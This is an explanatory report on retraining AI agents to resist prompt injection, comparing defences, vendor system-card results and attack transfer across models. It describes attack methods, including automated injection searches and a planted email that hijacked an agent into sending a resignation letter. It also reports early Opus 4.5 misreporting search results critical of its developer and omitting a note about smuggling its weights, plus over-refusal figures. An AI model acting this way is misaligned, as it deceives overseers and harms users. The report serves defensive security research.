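Hijacked tasks fell from 28 to 2 on Qwen3.6-27B and from 37 to 4 on GPT-OSS-20B, and both drops are far too large to be chance. The differences on Llama are much less certain because the undefended model was already hard to hijack. Even a result of no hijacks in 40 tasks is uncertain, since a model that would be hijacked in 7% of tasks on average would still have no hijacks in 40 tasks about one time in twenty.

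The undefended Llama result also makes the earlier training runs look worse. Genetic hijacked the original model on 7 of the 40 tasks, but after reinforcement learning on the older collections, the worst attack succeeded on 10 or 11. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the worst attack after training could have been ChatInject, which is effective against the undefended model. Still, they are little evidence that retraining on those collections made Llama any safer.

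PIPETTE's protection made Qwen3.6-27B somewhat less useful, mainly under attack. The model's benign utility fell only slightly, from 93.81% to 92.78%, but the share of attacked tasks it finished fell from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and to 90% under Genetic. At the travel company, a few more booking agents would go without a summary during an attack, but far fewer passports would be stolen.

Static tests would have missed most of the difference between the defences. On AgentDojo, five static attacks against Qwen3.6-27B succeeded an average of 0.52% of the time with SecOPD and 0.48% with PIPETTE, but the Genetic attack succeeded 30% and 5% of the time. PIPETTE's static results on the two small models, 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama, are therefore weak evidence that it would stop a persistent attacker. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the static rates were 0.70% and 0.50%.

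The study also compared PIPETTE with outside safeguards, using only static attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard let through 0.24% of ChatInject attacks, compared with 1.43% for PIPETTE. But PromptGuard discards everything in any document it flags, and the assistant completed only 16.19% of users' tasks with it, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE.

The adaptive tests used limited attackers. A language model with 4 billion weights wrote the injections, and the searches used their published instructions, with nothing added to exploit PIPETTE. He and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget may succeed more often.

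### Other studies that test on unseen attacks

Training with a single attack method can also protect against others. Chen and colleagues trained SecPO, their defence, with one search method and kept TAP, Genetic and PISmith for the test. They used 1,024 examples, allowing up to 800 attempts on each with TAP and Genetic and 10 with PISmith. These are the by-task success rates on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
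|---|---|---|---|
| Static set | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |

The researchers trained Meta SecAlign on simple attacks they had prepared in advance. It learned to resist the static set of attacks almost as well as SecPO did, but it did not learn to resist much else.

SecPO's results are stronger evidence than PIPETTE's because the sample is about 25 times as large. But TAP and Genetic resemble the search used in training, since all three use a language model to repeatedly revise the planted text in response to feedback. PISmith is less similar because it trains a separate attacker against each defended model, but it had far fewer attempts at each example.

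SecPO differs from Meta SecAlign in both its training attacks and its loss function, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately. Training on stronger attacks cut the success rates of all three unseen attack methods, by factors ranging from 1.5 to 14.5. Changing the loss function cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Stronger training attacks alone therefore helped little against at least one of the unseen methods.

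SecPO's success seems at odds with He and colleagues' warning about attackers that repeat themselves. SecPO may have succeeded because it attacks the model's current weights before every update, so a trick stops working once the model has learned to resist it. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so the first trick they found kept working. If this is right, refreshing the attacks produces some variety without a dictionary of strategies. Neither study tested this directly.

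The protection also carried over to different kinds of work. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks using ordinary written instructions, with no examples of an agent using tools. With 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks, Genetic hijacked the retrained model on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign. On 1,838 static cases from another benchmark, covering 12 kinds of work, the rates were 7.6% for the retrained model and 45.9% for Meta SecAlign.

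Injected instructions are often hardest to recognise when they are close to the user's own task. At the travel company, a planted instruction might be to put the wrong room dates in the draft reply. On 481 cases of this type, SecPO's rate was 12.3%, higher than its average but far below Meta SecAlign's 55.1%.

Peng and colleagues used three different methods to train versions of Qwen3.6-27B on data from the same source, about 19,000 examples with fairly simple injections. They then tested each version against PISmith, an attack not used in training. PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of the test examples after Meta SecAlign's preference training, 61.2% after reinforcement learning and 9.0% after SecOPD, their own token-level method. The variety of attacks in the training data can't explain these differences, so a developer with a narrow collection may gain more by changing its training method than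 by collecting more attacks.

The reinforcement learning version also lost the most utility. Its average score across seven benchmarks fell from 88.1% to 83.1%, while SecOPD's average stayed at 88.1%.

He and colleagues later retested the released SecOPD model and got less favourable results. Attack success rates were 15% for TAP and 30% for Genetic (see the table above), compared with 9.0% for PISmith in the earlier test. They also found that SecOPD reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by about 9 percentage points, while Peng and colleagues had found a drop of about 2. The attacks, tasks and benchmark versions differed, so both teams may be right. However, He and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, PIPETTE, which no independent group has had time to retest.

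The same defence can score very differently on the same benchmark. Peng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 28.9% against Meta SecAlign on the static set for Qwen3.6-27B, while Chen and colleagues report 2.9%, even though the two teams share members. They used different rules for what counted as a successful attack, which may account for some of the gap. It is therefore much safer to compare figures within one study than across studies.

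Several other teams have tried to train models on a wider range of attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender alongside an attacker that kept evolving, then tested the defender without further training on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta SecAlign. Both sets build on AgentDojo, where the defender had trained, so it faced new attacks in a familiar environment.

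*LocalAlign* (2026) varies the attackers' goals in training, concentrating on those close to the user's task. It reports attack success rates below 10% in most settings, including some where the attackers' goals were absent from training. It also concludes that earlier defences of this kind generalise poorly to unseen attacks, which fits Meta SecAlign's results.

A 2025 study, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker's output became more varied, and the defender learned to counter attacks that had beaten it before. As evidence that the attacks were new, the study reports that the original model assigned their text a much lower probability. But unlikely text doesn't necessarily contain a new strategy, as RL-Hammer's irrelevant additions demonstrate.

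### Attackers who respond to the defence

All these tests use attack methods fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a new defence and design an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defences, including some that trained models on attacks.

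The 2026 defences have held up better against Genetic, one of the attacks from that work. Its success rates were between 2.5% and 10% against PIPETTE and between 8.8% and 13.3% against SecPO. The same search broke earlier defences most of the time, so this is real progress. But both teams already knew about Genetic when they designed their tests, and future attackers will know about these defences.

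Retraining can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks while protecting it against others. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports that after a model that checks code for security flaws was retrained, two families of attack became much less successful but another became more successful.

The travel company's developer could see the same thing if training on hidden formatting made the assistant more likely to follow instructions disguised in some other way. The average success rate across all attacks might still fall, so the developer should compare the old and new models on each family of attacks separately, including families left out of the training set. If attacks from one family now succeed more often, the new version could be worse for any deployer whose attackers favour that family, even though it now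 ignores the supplier's email.

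## What retraining has achieved in models in public use

In these experiments, researchers mostly retrained small models to test an idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also trained models to resist prompt injection and released them to the public. Google and Anthropic have published attack success rates for theirs, and most of those rates fell sharply from one model to the next. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from training on attacks, because each new model also differs from the previous one in many other ways.

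### Google's Gemini 2.5

By the time Google DeepMind had retrained Gemini 2.5 in 2025, it had many attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing those attacks. The attacks succeeded on 92% of the prompts with Gemini 2.0 and 18% with Gemini 2.5, which looks like a large gain in security.

They then attacked Gemini 2.5 itself with the three search methods that had helped produce the training attacks. TAP and Actor Critic produce attacks in ordinary sentences, while Beam Search produces strings of random tokens. Each figure in the table is the share of test conversations in which the method's most effective text made the model send the user's passport number to the attacker.

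| Tool the attacker misuses | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Random strings almost stopped working, but a single well-written text still got the passport number in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that if they had stopped after the replay, they would have overestimated the model's resistance.

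Google DeepMind had kept the calendar tool out of the training set, and TAP's success rate fell by only 5 percentage points there, compared with 46 on email. If the developer trained the travel company's model only to stop forwarding passport scans by email, an attacker might still get the passport number by having the assistant write it into a calendar invitation.

But the missing tool can't be the whole explanation. The 1,799 replayed prompts used five tools that were also absent from training, and their success rate still fell to 18%. Actor Critic's rate fell further on the calendar than on email. The training therefore carried over to new tools, at least against old attacks and weaker attackers, but it gave very little protection when the strongest attacker could work on an unfamiliar tool.

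Attacking Gemini 2.5 also took no more work. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best text for each task, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues had estimated that a highly successful attack on the older model cost less than $10.

The reported average reduction of about 47% is a difference in percentage points. The average attack success rate roughly halved, from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5. TAP's figures are more relevant than the average, though, because an attacker who can choose a method will choose the most effective one.

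The researchers also tested the new model together with the warning about private data that had helped produce its training examples. For TAP's attack on the calendar, this gives a rare chance to compare a new model with an outside safeguard:

| | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

On this task, the warning reduced the rate far more than the new model did, though the warning can also block sharing that the user wants. Using both gave the lowest rate.

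Retraining did not visibly reduce Gemini's general ability. At launch, the retrained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, which put it level with other leading models. The ranking would probably not reveal a narrower problem, such as a reluctance to follow harmless instructions in an attachment.

Evidence on later Gemini models comes from other tests, so it can't extend this series. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attack success rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 92% on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. PromptArmor, which works in AI security, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its newer benchmark of attacks on office work, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That would suggest a much more resistant model,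 but PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own test as the hardest.

### OpenAI's Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had released a retrained version of the agent in its Atlas browser. Retraining starts with an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outside users, so its own attacker has more information than a criminal would.

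This attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply.

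When the attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated agents against it, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. Atlas users got the December version without having to report anything or decide whether to switch.

This is close to the loop that the travel company needs, but the attacks that led to the December release came from OpenAI's own attacker. OpenAI can also feed real attackers' tactics into the process, but it gives no example of retraining Atlas on a real attacker's attack.

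The announcement also doesn't report attack success rates before or after retraining, or how well the model performs ordinary tasks when it isn't under attack. It shows that a developer can retrain a model on a newly found attack and release it, but not how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The nearest later figures cover OpenAI's general models, not the Atlas agent. Anthropic, a competitor, published them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an account of how it tested the model. They come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. The benchmark replays 1,130 attacks that worked on several models, taken from a competition to hijack agents in 28 scenarios.

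With up to 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor, 20.0% of the time. Against two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, the attacker succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. These figures show no sign of progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but we can't use them to measure the effect of the December retraining because both models came out after it.

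VentureBeat cites an outside test by Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. VentureBeat adds that OpenAI's own system card has no equivalent figures. Leaving out such figures can make a developer look safer than one that publishes them.

### Anthropic's Claude Opus models

Anthropic publishes many more figures, and usually reports separate results for the model alone and for the model with outside safeguards. It trains Claude by reinforcement learning on injections placed in simulated web content, and rewards the model for recognising the planted instructions and refusing to follow them.

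When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it tested the model in its Chrome extension against an attacker with 100 attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's original launch, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic had mainly improved the classifiers that scan outside content for injections and the way the product guides the model after a classifier flags something.

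Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, went from 13.8% without safeguards to 1.9% with the same improved safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 with these safeguards therefore protected users better than Opus 4.5 would have without any.

The next table shows the browser results across later system cards. All rates are per attempt, and the 2026 rates are for models without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

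| Browser test | Model | Model alone | With outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 0.40% |
| February 2026, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 4.30% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the test between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the third column doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was 36 times as easy to hijack. The July version of the test uses attacks by professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The July results don't include Opus 4.6, so they don't show whether Opus 4.8 had also become weaker.

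Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. In the February test, Opus 4.6's rate was about a tenth of Opus 4.5's, and in the July test, Opus 5's rate was about a quarter of Opus 4.8's.

Results for computer use, in which the model operates programs through the screen, show more clearly how much the measured success rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic first reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts at each task. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gave results for the same model against a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded on 78.6% of the tasks. Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded less often, 17.8% of the time, but the figure for 200 attempts was again 78.6%.

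Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8. In the July test of computer use, Anthropic found that 200 attempts with thinking enabled succeeded on 1 of 14 tasks against Opus 5, compared with 7 of 14 against Opus 4.8.

The coding results from July need more caution, because the attacker practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. This resembles the replay that made Gemini 2.5 look resistant. If Opus 4.8 was among the models the attacker practised on, the comparison also favours Opus 5. The size of the improvement also depends on how it is counted. With thinking enabled, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, a factor of more than 12, but the number of scenarios broken at least once fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40.

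Extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A deployer can therefore change its exposure to attack without retraining, by turning extended thinking on or off.

Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But of the models tested as agents, it refused malicious requests least often, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Better resistance to attacks hidden in emails doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse more often when its own users try to misuse it.

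### What the zero for Opus 5 measures

In the July results, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explained that this result holds only with auto mode turned on.

Auto mode is a pair of outside safeguards. One inspects what the model reads and flags likely injections, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. An attack has to get past both. Anthropic gives these results for models with thinking enabled, counting a scenario as broken if any of ten attempts succeeded:

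| Model | Broken with the model alone | Broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 (63%) | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 (55%) | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 (7%) | 0 of 129 |

Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, although attackers broke more than half of the scenarios without it. A zero with auto mode is therefore mainly evidence about auto mode. The middle column shows Opus 5's own resistance, which is much better than Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Sonnet 5's. When Opus 5 ran without thinking, attackers broke 15 scenarios without auto mode and still none with it.

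Finding no failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if future scenarios resemble those in the test. A deployer that buys only the model doesn't get auto mode. The travel company's assistant runs in the company's own software, so the figures for the model alone are the better guide unless the company builds similar safeguards. Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, the product in this test, with safeguards and uses the model without them only for comparison.

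### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more, which raises the chance that an attack succeeds. The Decoder reported that a strong attack in Gray Swan's older benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

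1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

This gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but 99% for a hundred, far above the reported figure for that many. The attempts can't all have had the same independent chance of succeeding. Some targets must be much harder to break than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

A simple invented model comes very close to the reported figures. Suppose 37% of the targets never give way, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success:

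| Attempts | Reported | Same chance for every target | 37% of targets never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The close match doesn't prove that any target is unbreakable, because targets with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being broken per attempt would produce almost the same three numbers. A better attacker could find a way into those targets. But given this pattern, a low single-attempt rate averaged over all targets doesn't show whether the travel company's assistant is in the easy group, and if it is, a persistent attacker will almost certainly get in.

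The Decoder describes these as prompt injection rates, but they probably include jailbreaks. Anthropic published one chart for injections in outside material and another that also counted attacks by the user. After Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading errors in the benchmark, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5's rate for injections alone was 16.5% after a hundred attempts. This corrected figure is a better guide to the passport theft, though the higher ones illustrate the arithmetic.

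Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring too close to perfect for the results to tell them apart. On its replacement, the IPI benchmark, Anthropic reports that the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with fifteen, while the rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 0.5% to 5.5%. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, but it would have reached about 38% if the attempts had been independent. Here too, successes seem to be concentrated in the weaker targets.

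### How much of the improvement comes from retraining

The published results for Claude and Gemini compare whole releases, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining on attacks. Opus 5 resists attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but it is also more capable and was trained differently throughout. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 compared with Gemini 2.0. A clean test would give two copies of one model the same further training, except that only one copy's training would include the attacks, and then let an attacker adapt to each copy. Academic teams come closer to this when they compare a small model before and after adversarial retraining.

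Greater capability could raise or lower the rates, because a more capable model may be better at working out that an instruction in a supplier's email didn't come from the user, but also better at carrying it out. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions well are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably limited its gains against attacks in ordinary language. If so, retraining did more than the comparison with Gemini 2.0 suggests.

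Claude's browser results also suggest that capability isn't the main explanation. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed in 71 scenarios on its own, while Sonnet 5 failed in 9. Something other than general ability must have protected Sonnet 5. More or better training against injections is a plausible explanation, but the browser results don't show whether it was the cause.

A model that learns to ignore text planted in a prompt injection attack may also fail to mention text that the user would want to know about. In simulated tests, early versions of Opus 4.5 left out information they had found in two cases. In one, the model misreported fictional search results that criticized Anthropic's safety work. In the other, it did not mention a fictional note from an earlier copy of itself about how to smuggle out its weights. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and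 training data, and concluded that the best explanation was a side effect of its measures against prompt injection. The travel company should therefore check that a retrained assistant still reports unusual requests in its summaries.

Most of these figures also come from the company that sells the model. Anthropic decides which tests to report and when to replace them, even when Gray Swan supplies the attacks. It has explained its changes, and several of these changes made its own models look worse, as the stronger attacker did for Opus 4.5. This counts in its favour, but outsiders still can't rerun the internal browser test or check how Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios.

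The test conditions may also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic notes that the attackers in its tests can practise on the scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. But a real attacker may also think of an attack that no tester tried.

Hardly any of the evidence starts with an attack on a deployer's product, which is the largest gap for the travel company. Google's attacks came from automated search, OpenAI's from an attacker it had trained, and Anthropic's from red-teamers, contestants and automated tools. The one result from real use in the cards concerns safeguards outside the model. Anthropic reports that the updated classifiers released with Opus 4.6 raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in production traffic as the previous ones. With the same update, attackers broke 3 of 389 scenarios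 in Anthropic's browser test, up from 1 with the previous classifiers.

The travel company can find out how a new model would handle the supplier's email by replaying its own attack record, but not from any of these results. Even if the email no longer worked, the company wouldn't know whether its report was the reason, or whether the developer had ever trained on it.

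## Who gains from the retrained model and who pays for it

If the developer trains on the supplier's email and the next version of the model ignores it, most of the benefit will go to companies that never received the email. By then the travel company has already lost a customer's passport scan and spent staff time preparing the attack record. If it acted sensibly, it has also restricted what its assistant can send.

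### What each party gets

Retraining does nothing for the customer whose passport scan was stolen, but it gives the travel company some protection if the attacker tries again with a reworded email. The company may also be able to loosen its restrictions, so that the assistant can again send a passport scan to a hotel that needs one.

All other deployers that move to the new version get the same resistance to these attacks, even if they reported nothing. Their users benefit too, though few will know which model the product runs on.

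The developer pays for the training and gets a safer model to sell. It can also reuse the attacks, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained a larger model on attacks they had found against a smaller one. But customers can't easily see resistance to attack, so it's unclear how much more they will pay for it.

Rival developers gain if they hear about the attack, because their models often have the same weakness, but they may not hear about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models from different developers. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. Developers therefore didn't see the attacks on their rivals' closed models, though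 many of those attacks would probably have worked on their own models too.

### When an attack on one product works on another

An attack can do harm in a second product only if the model obeys the planted instruction and the product lets it carry the instruction out. The law firm's contract reader might obey the supplier's email but couldn't forward anything, because it has no tool for sending messages. A recruitment firm's assistant that reads and replies to applicants' emails does have such a tool, and it could obey almost the same text.

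In the 2023 game *Tensor Trust*, players tried to trick a model into granting access to an account. The researchers tried three of the players' attacks, which had shown some promise elsewhere, on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, using ten phrasings of a request that the chatbots normally refused. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting the chatbots to do something more serious took further changes by hand. These jailbreaks targeted models that are now long out of date, but they suggest that a copied attack's failure is weak evidence of safety, because a person can often repair the attack.

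In newer tests, how well an attack carried over to other models depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all 13 contest models and two others. Only 44 of the attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but these worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. These rates may be inflated, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

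*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry among web-browsing agents. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5 on a task also hijacked other models on that task 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model in this test, the figure was 39.1%.

An attack record is most useful to other developers, and most damaging if it leaks, when it comes from a product built on a model that resists attacks well. If the travel company's assistant runs on a weak model, its record may be of little use to developers of stronger ones.

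Attackers can develop an attack without access to the product they are targeting. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers built malicious web pages against one small model, then showed a selection of them, unchanged, to agents running on two other models with the same defences. The pages compromised those agents between 84% and 95% of the time on average. These pages had worked almost every time on the original model, so an average attack would probably transfer less well.

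The software around the model also matters. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested attacks on several coding assistants while switching the model behind them. Its attack succeeded 95% of the time on the assistant Cline running GPT-5, but 26% of the time across all combinations. One exploit relied on GitHub Copilot putting all its tool descriptions on a single line, and it stopped working when the researchers changed the model. Two products that share a model can therefore differ in how exposed they are, as can two copies of the same product running different models.

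Moving an attack to a different kind of work can make it easier to notice. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compared attacks that kept one goal while the user's task changed with attacks reused across new tasks and new goals. The assistant did its ordinary work about as well as usual in the first case but finished less of it in the second. A booking agent who gets no summary is more likely to investigate than one who gets a good summary, even if the attack has also stolen a passport.

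Still, one person's attack can work on many products. Dziemian and colleagues found a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With only small edits, it worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which attackers could reuse one template by replacing only the harmful request. It worked on 58% of the forbidden behaviours tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer also tended to have similar weaknesses, so switching to another model from its current supplier might not solve the travel company's problem.

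The most effective attack strategies vary with the type of product. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the top three against agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen, and only one strategy appeared in more than one list. Retraining on the supplier's email will therefore probably help the recruitment firm more than it helps a coding assistant.

### Deployers the new model doesn't protect

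A deployer that has pinned an older version of the model keeps the weakness until it switches to the retrained one. It may have good reasons to wait. For example, a clinic that has checked its scheduling tool against hundreds of past appointments can't assume the new version would handle them the same way. Attackers don't need to find out who has switched, because they can send the same email to everyone.

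Outside safeguards can protect a pinned version, but their effectiveness varies. Anthropic tested filters that inspect what Claude reads while it operates a computer. With extended thinking on, the filters reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%. The rate for the newer Opus 5 was 0.54% without filters. The filters helped more in coding, where they cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. In both settings, a customer who stayed on Opus 4.8 and relied on filters would have been much less safe than one who switched to Opus 5, although training on attacks is only one of many differences between the two models.

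Companies that have downloaded a model's weights are even harder to reach, because the developer can't update their copies. They may also face attacks that nobody else does. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that work on a Qwen model with public weights, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model. Publishing these attacks gives Qwen's developer free training data without exposing the customers of closed models. But until those running the Qwen model replace it, anyone can look up attacks that work on it.

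People who download a model often compress it to save computing power, which can change its behaviour. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested one family of compression methods in *Decomposed Trust*. The compressed models were generally harder to mislead with altered inputs, but worse at keeping personal details from earlier in a conversation private. That loss of privacy would worry a company whose assistant handles passports.

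Deployers can also weaken the protection by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Asante and colleagues found that fine-tuning for mathematics or programming could make models more vulnerable to misleading inputs. They tested sentences reworded to make the model misclassify them, which are quite different from prompt injections, and most of their models belong to the old Llama 2 family. But the result fits what is known about forgetting. Deployers that fine-tune also have to repeat the work on each new version of the model before they can use it.

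Retraining helps least when the product's own design was at fault. It can't help software that pastes outside emails into the system prompt, where the model is supposed to obey them. If an assistant has permission to open every customer's documents when it needs only one customer's, the retrained model would be fooled less often, but each successful attack could do as much damage as before.

### Faster fixes that are easier to undo

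The travel company needs a few minutes to stop its assistant from sending attachments, and about as long to restore that permission or add a warning to the system prompt. In Google DeepMind's calendar test, such a warning did far more to stop the strongest attack than retraining did.

Training can be quick, taking less than a day for some small models. But the developer first has to reproduce the attack and build the training set, then test and release the new model. Developers rarely publish how long all this takes. Adversa's attack on Grok still worked 11 weeks after it was reported. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so even customers of a company that releases models quickly could wait two months for the next one, with no guarantee that it would address a particular report.

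Filters are also easier to correct when they block too much. The filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, stopped people from searching source code for security flaws, which programmers need to do to fix their own software. When Anthropic released Opus 5 the following month, it allowed these searches but still blocked searching compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want to do. Anthropic could make this change without altering the underlying model.

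Undoing a change to the weights is much more complicated. A developer can go back to the old version, but this brings back the weakness and removes every other improvement in the new one. The developer may also struggle to work out what went wrong, as the investigation into Opus 4.5's missing information showed.

Safeguards outside the model can also reduce how many tasks the assistant completes. In a study by He and colleagues, the assistant used CaMeL, a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, before outside text can influence them. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of static attacks from 33.29% to 1.71% of attacked tasks. But the assistant then finished 37.05% of users' attacked tasks, down from 44.48% with no defence, because some tasks depend on what the outside text contains. The travel company would notice this whenever a hotel's reply changed what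 the booking agent needed to do next.

### What retraining costs

For a small model, computing power is probably a minor expense. Chen and colleagues' longest reported run used 288 GPU-hours, which would cost $864 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Leading commercial models are far larger, and the developer also has to pay the people who reproduce the attacks, review the training data and test the result.

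The retrained model may also cost more to run. The method from He and colleagues trains the model to check outside text for instructions before acting, and deployers usually pay for every token the model reads or writes. On tasks with no attack, their retrained Qwen3-4B used 8% more tokens for travel work and 16% more for office work, but 28% fewer for banking. Every customer would pay the difference on every task, even if nobody ever attacks them. MELON, an outside safeguard that runs the task a second time with the user's request masked, used 58% more tokens for travel work, but only the deployers that choose it pay for it.

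#### Refusing legitimate requests

Over-refusal could easily cost customers more than the training costs the developer. Most measurements of over-refusal come from models trained to refuse harmful requests from users, so they are a better guide to the side effects of retraining on jailbreaks than of retraining on injections.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that one such training method, Deep Alignment, increased refusals compared with the original model, often by double-digit percentages, even on standard questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a different method, which rarely led to refusals.

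A model in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), trained on 465 pairs of better and worse answers, refused about 85% of toxic prompts but also about 41% of benign ones. Repeating the training five times barely changed the result. These rates describe the finished model's behavior, so they don't show how much of the refusing came from those 465 pairs.

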